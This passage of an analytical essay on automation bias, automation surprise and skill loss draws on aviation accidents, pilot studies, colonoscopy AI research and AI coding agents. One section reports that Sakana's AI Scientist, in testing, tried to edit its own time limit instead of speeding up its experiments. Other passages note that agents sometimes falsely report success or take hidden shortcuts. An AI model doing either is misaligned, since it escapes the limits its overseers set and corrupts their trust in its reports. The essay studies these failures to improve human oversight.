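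| Flight | What the crew did about the nose-down trim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | Countered several movements, noticed the automatic trimming and cut off the trim motor. The captain switched it on again, the problem came back, and he cut it off for good. | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 movements with the thumb switches, but did not fully counter the last few. | Crashed |
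| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second, then cut off the trim motor with the nose still trimmed down. The motor was apparently on again shortly before the crash. | Crashed |

Boeing's assessment allowed pilots three seconds to respond, but both Lion Air crews took about eight, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The KNKT thought the longer time understandable. In findings quoted by AirInsight, an aviation website, it noted that the crew was reacting to the growing force on the column, not to the activation of MCAS, and first countered that force by pulling. Pilots can't respond within three seconds to an event they have no way of perceiving. The KNKT concluded that the assumptions about crew response "turned out to be incorrect", according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX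 report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

The extra five seconds can't be the whole explanation, though, because one of the two Lion Air crews landed safely. It helped that this crew discovered the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then ran something close to an experiment, turning the trim motor off, on and off again. But the problems he reported to an engineer after landing, as the NTSB lists them, were disagreeing instruments and a warning light, not the automatic trimming.

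On Flight 610, the captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations of MCAS. Barshi and colleagues found no sign that he told the first officer what he was doing, and suggest he may not have been fully conscious of it himself. His corrections may have hidden the fault from the first officer, much as Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide faults. When he handed over control, the aircraft was in trim and seemed to be flying normally. The first officer did not correct enough for the next activations, and the aircraft dived.

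The Ethiopian crew discussed and used the correct cut-off switches but still crashed, so it is hard to attribute the accidents to ignorance of MCAS alone. The switches stopped further automatic movement of the stabilizer but did not reverse the movement that had already happened, so the crew had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. Even when a crew works out what is wrong, it may be too late for the standard remedy to work easily.

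### Accidents that "go sour"

Woods and Sarter describe accidents as "going sour" when a problem that looks minor, and from which people could in principle recover, grows worse through a series of small misunderstandings. The people and the automation respond in ways that each seem reasonable but together "manage" the situation into danger. The pattern first appeared in a study of operating-room incidents. In aviation, an accident in which a working aircraft flies into the ground is called "controlled flight into terrain". Woods and Sarter suggest that "managed flight into terrain" would describe some of these accidents better, because the automation was flying and the crew was supervising it.

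They give two reasons why such accidents are rare. Skilled people usually stop the sequence in time, and several other things have to go wrong, such as fatigue, poor communication or a situation that training did not cover. Asiana 214 fits their account closely, because being too high five miles from the runway is a routine problem that the crew could have solved by abandoning the landing and trying again. The 737 MAX accidents fit it less well, because a stall warning just after take-off is alarming from the start.

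One weakness of the category is that one of its tests relies on hindsight. Woods and Sarter propose asking whether reviewers afterwards say things like "all the data was available, so why did nobody put it together?", but people say that after many accidents, whatever caused them. The idea is more useful as a warning to investigators. If an accident took six small steps, they may be tempted to fix the easiest one, perhaps by moving a display or sending crews a reminder, and leave alone the complexity that produced the other five.

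Woods and Sarter also describe an "escalation principle" that helps explain why small problems grow. As a problem gets worse, people have more to monitor, discuss and work out, so using an awkward machine takes the most attention when they have the least to spare. On the MAX, one bad sensor reading set off several alerts at once, and the crew had to sort out which mattered.

### AI agents and the three conditions

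Woods and Sarter quote a 1995 joke that defines a software agent as a program whose interface is so obscure that its user must think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person". AI agents now edit files, run commands and send messages for people who give them a goal in ordinary language. All three conditions for surprise apply to these agents, in some ways more strongly than to an autopilot.

An agent may carry out dozens of steps after one instruction and change its plan when a step fails. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes delegating an action from delegating discretion, the judgement about how to get something done. A pilot who sets an altitude delegates an action. Someone who asks an agent to "fix the failing tests" also lets it decide what counts as a fix. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution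 gap". They argue that errors can enter both when the agent turns a goal into a plan and when it carries out the plan.

**Gaps in the user's mental model.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarizes research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They also grew distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. Experts relied too much on agents when working slightly outside their own field, for instance in an unfamiliar programming language.

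These shortcuts are understandable. A plan is often a fair guide, but someone who reads only the plan will miss any departure from it, just as the Asiana trainee knew what he had selected but not what the autothrottle then did. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests may not be an independent check.

Feedback can be weak because there is too little of it or too much. The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* displayed only two letters, while an AI agent may produce pages of reasoning, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. The agent's data is available, but it is not very observable in Woods and Sarter's sense. Some of it may also be false, since agents sometimes report success when a step has failed.

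The user of an agent, like a pilot, will often discover a problem from its effects. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory whose members gave agents ordinary research tasks and examined the results afterwards. In some cases an agent seemed to have finished a task, and only closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

### An agent that edited its own time limit

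In 2024, the software company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out a whole research project, from having the idea to running the experiments and writing the paper. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. According to the developers' account, which Passi and Singh quote, when experiments ran over the limit in testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

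The developers had apparently thought of the limit as a rule that the agent had to work within, but it was a line in a file, and the agent's job included editing files. The surprise arose because the users misunderstood what the agent could change, not because a sensor had failed or someone had selected the wrong mode.

This incident was harmless compared with a plane crash, and the developers were testing the system to find such behaviour. But the same kind of gap could be destructive, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer asks an agent to clear out the test records before a demonstration. One command can empty either the test database or the live one, depending on a line in a settings file. A colleague changed that line yesterday to point to the live database, so when the agent runs the command, it deletes the customers' records.

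This is a mode error in the original sense, because the command would have been right in one configuration but the system was in another. But the agent made the error that surprised the developer. She had typed no command, so she had no occasion to consider which database was connected.

### Approval fatigue

The usual protection against such actions is to make the agent ask first. When OpenAI announced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the system would request permission before taking any consequential action.

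If the requests come often, people stop reading them closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this approval fatigue. Skitka's students may have ignored the "Verify" prompt for the same reason.

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and reading one properly takes 30 seconds. A careful user then spends 100 minutes a day reading requests and sees about one harmful one per working week. If careful reading catches nine harmful requests in ten, it is worth the time only if a harmful action would lose the user more than about nine and a quarter hours of work. Losing a customer database would do far more damage than that, and a badly named file far less. It would therefore be sensible to read some requests closely and approve the rest without close reading, if the user could tell which ones needed it.

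Requests for permission often don't prevent these surprises. They work best against actions that look dangerous, and an action that later surprises the user often looked ordinary when she approved it. A request to edit a file looks much the same whether the file contains a spelling mistake or a time limit. The developer in the invented case might well have approved "clear test records", since she had asked for that.

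Passi and Singh argue that an agent loses most of its value if someone has to review every step, but that with too few chances to see and redirect its work, people supervise it in name only. They add that a pause button is useless to people who can't tell when to press it. They also expect highly reliable agents to be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

### How agents differ from cockpit automation

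Engineers can list every mode of an airliner's automation and every condition that leads from one mode to another, then compare the list with what pilots believe. Barshi and colleagues recommend doing this during design, and say that it would have exposed the conflict over the floor switch before the MAX flew. But as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, AI agents are useful precisely because they can handle tasks that nobody has spelled out in steps, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions they might take. A pilot can learn what HOLD does from one bad experience, while a developer whose agent has once edited a time limit learns that this can happen, but not when it will happen again.

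Classic mode errors are still possible because agent products have settings, and many let users choose which actions need permission. A user may expect an agent to ask before deleting files, not knowing that a colleague has turned that setting off. The trainee who thought the autothrottle was still holding his speed made much the same mistake.

Agents also often leave more time for recovery than aircraft do. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its crew thinks, but a developer can often halt an agent and restore an earlier version of the files. Many surprises that would be deadly in a cockpit therefore take an afternoon to fix. But nobody can recall a message that the recipient has read, or restore a database without a backup. And because users may not be watching the agent, they can discover what it did days later, when other work already depends on the result.

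Finally, a developer can ask an agent why it did something. Pilots had to work out why the automation had done something from the manual or ask an instructor, who might not know either. But the agent's reply, however fluent, does not always reflect what led to its actions, so the developer should check it against the record of commands before acting on it.

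## Whether bias and surprise are one problem or two

On one view, automation bias and automation surprise are parts of the same problem. When people check too little, a mismatch can grow between what they expect and what the automation is doing, and automation surprise is the late discovery of that mismatch. This seems to describe a developer who skims an agent's plan, approves it without checking further, and later finds the live database empty.

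The *Royal Majesty* fits this view well. The ship drifted about 17 miles off course in 34 hours, or half a mile an hour if the drift was steady. If the officers had compared the GPS with the Loran-C receiver every four hours, they could have found the problem when the ship was at most two miles off course. They did not, and discovered it only when the ship ran aground. The cable would have failed either way, but regular checks would have made the surprise smaller.

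The argument works only for mismatches that take time to grow. In *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) collected 48 cases of surprise from interviews with 20 airline pilots. In one, a captain on approach meant to disconnect the autothrottle but pressed the nearby go-around button, which abandons the landing. The aircraft went to full power, raised its nose 30 degrees and climbed 600 to 700 feet before he had disconnected the automation. The mismatch began when he pressed the button and was obvious within seconds, so earlier checking could not have caught it.

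Bias and surprise can also occur separately, as these four examples show.

| | Automation surprise | No automation surprise |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation bias** | The *Royal Majesty*'s officers trust the GPS over other evidence until the ship runs aground | A dermatologist gives up a right answer for an AI assistant's wrong one and never finds out |
| **No automation bias** | A crew gets an unexpected warning, checks it and finds that it is false | A dermatologist considers the assistant's wrong answer and keeps her own right one |

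The false warning is another case that Rankin and colleagues collected. A crew was descending on a computed path when a voice alert announced that the aircraft was off the glideslope, the correct angle of descent. Every display showed it exactly on the path. The airline allowed this type of approach only in daylight and good visibility, so the crew could confirm their position by looking outside, and they continued. An inaccurate air-pressure figure from the airport had caused the warning. The automation surprised the crew, but they had not relied on it in place of checking.

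Both dermatologists come from the CORA study. AI advisers can easily produce bias without surprise, because nothing visible happens when someone accepts bad advice. A hospital that counted only the times an AI system surprised its staff would miss most of these errors.

Automation bias and automation surprise are distinct problems, although one often leads to the other. Researchers disagree more about how often this happens and whether people surprised by automation have usually been paying too little attention.

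### Attention or sensemaking

Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model of "complacency and automation bias" starts with people's attention. Uneventful use makes people check less or take in less of what they see, so they miss failures. The model can naturally be extended to surprise, which on this account comes when something draws people's attention to what they have been missing.

Rankin and colleagues start instead with how a crew makes sense of its situation. They build on work by the psychologist Gary Klein and others, who use "frame" to mean a person's current explanation of what is going on. The frame links observations and creates expectations, which guide where the person looks next. A surprise occurs when an observation doesn't fit the frame. People may then explain the observation away, extend the frame to include it, compare several possible frames or switch to a new one. If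 they can't find one that fits, they may stop looking and fall back on something they know, such as flying by hand.

One of their cases shows how a frame can mislead people. While a captain was out of the cockpit, a fuel imbalance warning appeared. The first officer saw that one wing tank held 600 kg less than the other and decided that there was a leak. When the captain returned, the first officer told him this, and he was soon convinced too. They worked through the fuel-leak checklist and shut down a healthy engine. They never noticed that the fuller tank still held as much fuel as before take-off, which a leak on the other side wouldn't explain. The real fault was a damaged valve between the fuel systems.

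The automation correctly reported an imbalance, but the first officer misdiagnosed it, and the crew acted on that diagnosis while a gauge contradicted it. This looks a lot like automation bias, even though the wrong diagnosis came from a person. If people cling to their own wrong explanations in much the same way as to a machine's, some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general difficulty in giving up an explanation that seems to work.

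In another case, a crew got a warning that their airspeed sensors disagreed, but all the airspeed displays matched. They first assumed, reasonably, that the warning system was faulty. Then a wind-shear failure message appeared, and the autothrottle added power during the descent. The captain estimated that the confusion lasted three or four minutes before he switched off the automation and flew by hand. It is hard to blame these pilots for inattention, because they were comparing every instrument they had and couldn't reconcile the readings.

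The interviews give detailed examples of how surprise develops but can't show how common each kind is. The pilots were recalling events, sometimes ones in which they had made mistakes, and 14 of the 20 were instructors or examiners. Rankin and colleagues treat the accounts as approximate and draw no statistics from them.

In a later experiment that tested part of the approach, Mohrmann and Field (2026, *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*) found that training increased pilots' planning for contingencies. Pilots whose performance improved also tended to spend more time managing uncertainty, but the correlations were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

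### A survey of 200 airline pilots

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, tried to decide between the two accounts with a questionnaire. Two hundred airline pilots responded, recruited largely through the Dutch pilots' union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. The questionnaire asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 reported such a surprise. The survey put the rate at about three surprises a year for each pilot, or roughly one in every 110 flights at the median of 28 flights a month.

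In 90% of the automation surprises, the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one event caused damage. De Boer and Dekker estimate that, about once every three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report.

They derived three predictions from each account and compared them with the answers of those 180 pilots.

| | Attention account | Sensemaking account | What the pilots reported |
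|---|---|---|---|
| Trust afterwards | Falls considerably | Need not fall | 59% reported no change, and 9% a loss in the upper half of the scale |
| Who discovers the mismatch | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | 89% discovered it themselves, 7% through an alarm and 5% through a colleague |
| Main cause | Too much trust and poor situation awareness | Poor knowledge of the automation in that situation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% a lack of system knowledge |

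De Boer and Dekker also report figures of 12% for excessive trust and 8% for poor situation awareness. They conclude that the results fit the sensemaking account on all three points, and that airlines should address the system's complexity rather than pilots' shortcomings. Dekker already held a view on this, having called complacency a folk model with Hollnagel thirteen years earlier. His earlier view doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but each of the three predictions has problems.

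The survey could count only surprises that pilots had noticed. Its wording also favoured surprises they discovered themselves, because pilots ask "What is it doing now?" when they see the aircraft do something odd. A pilot whose colleague points out that he has selected the wrong mode is more likely to say "Oh, yes". The 89% figure for self-discovery may therefore largely reflect what the survey asked for.

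The prediction is also doubtful. A pilot who has been checking too little can still notice for himself when the aircraft starts climbing, so the attention account doesn't require an alarm or a colleague to alert him. The sensemaking account doesn't rule out such help either. Rankin and colleagues write that most of the cases they describe had clear indications, such as visual and audio warnings, and in the go-around case the first officer told the captain which button he had pressed.

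The 12% for excessive trust seems to use a different base from the larger figures. The 180 pilots could each choose several causes, and they gave 315 in all. They chose excessive trust 38 times, which is 12% of the 315 causes but 21% of the 180 surprises. The 63% for system malfunction must be a share of surprises, because 63% of 315 is 198, which is more than the total number of surprises. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, as the chart's caption implies, pilots blamed excessive trust about as often as lack of knowledge.

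Pilots cited poor situation awareness in 25 surprises (14%). Depending on how many pilots ticked both causes, between 21% and 35% of surprises involved at least one of the causes that the attention account emphasizes. When asked about surprises in general, the pilots gave lack of knowledge an average of 3.1 and excessive trust 2.9 on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very often), which is not a decisive difference.

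The result therefore depends on how to read "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker count it as poor understanding of the system, because real faults are rare in aircraft systems. The Asiana case gives this some support, since an instructor there called the autothrottle's normal behaviour an "anomaly". But surprises are rare too. If they occur on one flight in 110, a fault that occurs on one flight in 200 could still cause about half of them. Maintenance records for the flights where a pilot was surprised would help show how often something was broken, which reliability figures for all flights don't show.

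The reinterpretation also weakens the pilots' other answers. If more than half of them were wrong about whether the aircraft had malfunctioned, there is little reason to believe that they had not trusted it too much just because they said so. People are probably worse at judging their own attention than at judging a machine. After the false engine fire in the 1998 simulator study, many pilots remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

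Forty-one per cent of the pilots reported some loss of trust afterwards, though most of these reported a small one. Statistical tests showed that the answers were not spread evenly over the six-point scale, but neither account predicts an even spread. Under the attention account, as De Boer and Dekker describe it, one failure *may* reduce trust considerably, but need not. Some of the pilots in the sensemaking interviews said they had known enough not to trust the automation, even though they didn't understand what was wrong.

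Pilots' trust may also have fallen after a surprise and recovered before they answered the questionnaire. If surprises happen three times a year at random, the last one would have been about four months earlier on average, and a typical pilot makes over a hundred flights in that time. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports limit their findings and that rating trust long after the event is difficult.

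The survey is good evidence that automation surprise is a regular and mostly harmless part of airline flying. It doesn't show which account is right, and the two are less opposed than the comparison suggests. The attention account mainly explains why a mismatch goes unnoticed, while the sensemaking account is best at explaining what happens once someone notices it. They overlap when people look at contrary evidence without taking it in, as some of Manzey's students seem to have done. The attention account attributes this to reduced attention, and the sensemaking account to a frame that led the students to expect a match. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to record both where people look and what they expect to see.

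### When trust falls too far

Noticing a failure can also lead to the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects even advice that is better than their own judgement. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of research on working with AI, Tong (2026) reports that people working with AI on judgement tasks tend to do worse than the AI alone, and attributes this partly to an imbalance between aversion and automation bias. Both errors can occur in one group, as they did among the dermatologists with CORA.

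Losing trust in automation is sometimes justified. The captain with the conflicting airspeed warnings was right to stop relying on his automation for the rest of that descent. Refusing to use an autopilot for the next year would have been aversion. CORA was wrong on two questions in sixteen, on average. Similarly, a physician who gave it up altogether after learning of those errors would have gone back to her unaided accuracy, which for the group meant about two more wrong answers in every sixteen.

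Sometimes a surprise is no reason to trust the system less. One pilot in the Dutch survey said that if the crew programs a new approach while already on one, the aircraft may turn back towards the starting point. He knew exactly why, but it still surprised him for a fraction of a second. He had learned nothing new about the system's reliability, so it was right for his trust to stay the same.

Experience also affects how much trust people lose after a surprise. A pilot who has had nine surprises in 1,000 flights and then has a tenth will raise her estimate of how often they happen from 0.9% to about 1%. Someone who has used an AI agent 20 times without trouble and then sees it delete a file has gone from no failures to one in 21, or nearly 5%. Even if both respond sensibly, the new user should lose far more trust. This may be another reason most of the experienced airline pilots reported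 no change.

Manzey's group found that an aid's failures affect people more than its successes do, so trust should fall quickly and return slowly. A simple model shows what that means. Let *T* be the share of occasions on which a person expects the machine to be right. After each success and each failure it changes as follows:

after a success: *T* becomes *T* + *a*(1 − *T*)

after a failure: *T* becomes *T* − *bT*

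Here *a* and *b* are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how strongly the person reacts, with *b* larger than *a*. If *T* is 0.90, *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.30, one failure reduces trust to 0.63, and it takes 26 successes in a row to get back to 0.90. (These values are invented. Real people also care about how bad the failure was and whether they understand it.)

Those 26 successes can restore trust only if the person sees them. An airline pilot whose employer expects her to use the autopilot will see them within weeks. A doctor who is free to close the chatbot may stop using it and never see them, so her distrust can last even if the chatbot is excellent. This is the reverse of learned carelessness, in which people who stop checking a machine no longer see the failures that would make them more careful.

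However, questionnaire measures of trust don't establish how people will behave. A pilot may report unchanged trust and still look at the mode display more often for a month. The Dutch survey didn't cover this kind of change in behavior, which matters most for safety.

### Does "cognitive bias" fit?

The term fits automation bias reasonably well in the laboratory studies, where people had usable contrary evidence and their errors still tended to agree with the machine, but it fits badly where people had no time to check the machine or nothing to check it against.

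Algorithm aversion can also be a bias by the same test, though here the error is relying on advice too little. To establish this bias, researchers need to know that the advice was better than the person's own judgement on that kind of case, and that the person could have known this. A doctor who has seen an AI assistant make one serious error and has no record of its overall accuracy may be cautious rather than biased.

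Automation surprise is an event rather than a tendency, so it is not a bias. It also requires the person to notice something. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers would have been better off if something had surprised them on the first afternoon. A training programme that treated surprise as a thinking error to eliminate could reward pilots for reporting fewer surprises, even if they reported fewer because they were noticing less.

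People may still be biased in how they respond to a surprise, as when the crew with the fuel imbalance kept believing they had a leak. But people need some reluctance to give up an explanation. A single odd reading often comes from a bad sensor, and a pilot who reconsidered everything at each one would struggle to complete a flight. This crew's persistence is easier to call an error because their checklist included steps to rule out other causes of an imbalance, and the reading that contradicted a leak was available before they shut the engine down.

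## Awareness and skill lost while the automation works

The crew that shut down a healthy engine had been paying attention to their fuel and still reached the wrong explanation. A supervisor who has left the work to a machine for months is in a worse position when it fails, because she may not know the state of the process and may no longer be good at the task she has to take over. She can lose both the awareness and the skill without noticing, since she needs neither while the machine works.

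Researchers describe such a supervisor as "out of the loop". From moment to moment, she has lost situation awareness, which Endsley, in a definition most researchers accept, describes as knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. According to Endsley, people who lose this awareness have difficulty noticing that the system has failed and then working out what state it is in.

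In the warehouse, poor awareness accounts for the two and a half hours before the supervisor noticed anything, and for much of the time she spent testing fuses. Rusty skills add further delay after the diagnosis. The store warmed by eight degrees in just under three hours, so at that rate it would warm by nearly another degree during twenty minutes spent looking for the manual. Lost skill can also slow the diagnosis, as Bainbridge pointed out.

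### Decisions after an expert system fails

In the best-known experiment on awareness, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules meant to capture a specialist's knowledge. The experimenters compared five levels of help, from none to full automation. Then the system failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

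People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Both awareness and performance after the failure tended to be worse at higher levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely reason is a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a program choose a route can look at the options without making the comparisons they would need to choose one themselves.

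The level of automation affected both awareness and decision speed, so the experiment doesn't prove that low awareness caused the slow decisions. But lost skill is an unlikely explanation, since people don't forget much during a laboratory session. The experiment suggests that people can fall out of the loop well before their skills fade.

### The more the machine does

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the same function or also performed a later one. The four functions run from acquiring information to carrying out an action.

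Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if every increase in automation brings a higher result and −1 if every increase brings a lower one. They then averaged tau across experiments.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
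|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further.

The evidence is strong for routine performance, reasonably good for performance after failure, and weaker for awareness and workload. The awareness result is borderline statistically significant, and it partly measures automation bias because Onnasch and colleagues counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness. The published p-value for workload is 0.056, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.11, which is weak evidence that more automation made the work feel easier.

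The results of individual experiments also conflicted. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, more automation was associated with better awareness and higher workload, but had almost no relation to performance after a failure. Ranks also show only the direction of an effect, so a one-second delay counts as much as a one-minute delay.

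Onnasch and colleagues found that the harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared systems across that boundary, they report a correlation of −0.90 between this move and performance after failure. They attribute this to the generation effect, people's tendency to remember things better when they produce them themselves. Operators have to keep the system's state in mind to select each action, but no longer have to once the machine selects it.

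The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the boundary is weaker than it looks. Judging by the results for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a failure. Manzey's group, which includes two of the people who did the meta-analysis, ran both. The boundary should be tested elsewhere before anyone designs a power station around it.

More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. They would prefer to study complex settings directly and derive principles from them. All but four of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students.

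If the boundary is real, it matters a great deal for AI products. A program that summarizes a contract leaves the lawyer to decide what to do. One that recommends signing crosses the boundary, and an agent that sends the signed copy goes further. A lawyer who gets only a summary has to think about the contract before she acts, so she should be better prepared to continue if the program fails.

### What 16 airline pilots had kept

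Skill usually fades over months or years, so researchers have to look for its loss in people who have used automation for a long time. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots who had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the experimenters varied which parts of the automation were available.

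Their hand-flying held up well. All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in flying by the basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally. During the arrival, without the autopilot or the flight director, they strayed substantially from their assigned course on one of 48 occasions, from their altitude on five and from their speed on seven. With the autopilot, the figures were zero, one and four, and the differences were not statistically significant. The main exception was speed control after an abandoned landing, where they made errors on 12 of 32 occasions in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

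They had more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it. Most still remembered how to use the older radio equipment. All but one could tune it, and all but one could fly to a beacon with it. But they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven misidentified the point at which a crew must give up the landing if it can't see the runway, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no such errors.

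The experimenters also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Found the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
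| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each problem, but many were slow to investigate it or to stop following the bad instrument. In the altimeter test, all five pilots who didn't look at another altimeter strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who looked. The airspeed fault was harder because no instrument showed the correct airspeed. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem, and one did so 13 times.

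Casner told Inside Science (*How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance*, 2014) that people who once learned hand-eye skills well keep them, but that cognitive skills, such as navigating and troubleshooting, need more practice. A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had found the same difference. They trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and their ability to work things out had declined significantly.

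### Where the pilots' thoughts were

Airline pilots do not stop flying for four months, and they can practise navigation in their heads by following what the computer does. To see whether they did, Casner and colleagues asked them about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time. This fell to 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and to 7% when they flew by hand without it.

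Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76), but their hand-flying was no worse. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their reasoning skills in practice by following the computer's work, and lose them when they stop. If so, a supervisor who keeps track of the process is also practicing part of the job.

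The study can't establish this, though. Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, so the ones who navigated badly may never have been much good at it. A pilot who is easily distracted could also do badly in the test without having lost any skill. And with only 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. John Hansman of MIT told Inside Science that the sample was reasonable because realistic simulator studies are expensive. That is fair, but the estimate is still imprecise.

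Disuse does not easily explain why pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, hours of practice are a poor measure of readiness, because a pilot can rehearse the same failure every year and still not know how to investigate a new one.

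### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The closest equivalent for AI comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. Their main purpose is often to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen.

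*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared detection rates at four Polish centres for about three months before and after the centres introduced such a system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the AI was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

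| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI, aided | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for this, since the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues assume that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. But a doctor who looks less carefully has not necessarily lost the ability to recognize an adenoma, and might return to her old detection rate within weeks if the AI went away, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The study did not follow the doctors after a withdrawal of the AI, so it can't distinguish lost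 ability from reduced effort.

Another possible explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection rates both with and without AI. The bottom row of the table shows that even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative improvement of about 20%, which would have raised the pre-AI rate of 28.4% to about 34%.

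The patients had changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

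The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, unaided detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that chance could explain. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

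*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance falls after they use AI, and treats this study as an early signal. However, a larger study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre in Japan for three years after AI was introduced in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25% continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

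AI might plausibly improve a doctor's unaided work, because each time it marks a growth that she was about to pass over, she sees straight away what she missed, which rarely happens otherwise. The Japanese study was not randomized and took place at a single centre, so the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* overstates the case when it calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. The editorial also notes that the study team included developers of such systems. The Japanese doctors, like the Polish ones, kept working without AI some of the time, so neither study shows what happens to a doctor who uses it for every patient.

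If unaided detection does fall, how much this matters depends on how often the AI is absent. Let *s* be the share of examinations with AI, *g* the improvement in those examinations over the doctor's old detection rate, and *d* the drop in the others. Overall detection then changes by

*s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *d*

Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 points across 20 randomized trials. With *g* = 8.1 and their own figure of 6 for *d*, the clinic benefits overall if it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations. But they suspect that the trials measured the gain against doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. If their unaided rate had fallen by the same 6 points, AI would add only 2.1 points to the old rate, and the clinic would have to use it in more than 74% of examinations to benefit overall.

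### Skills that people never acquire

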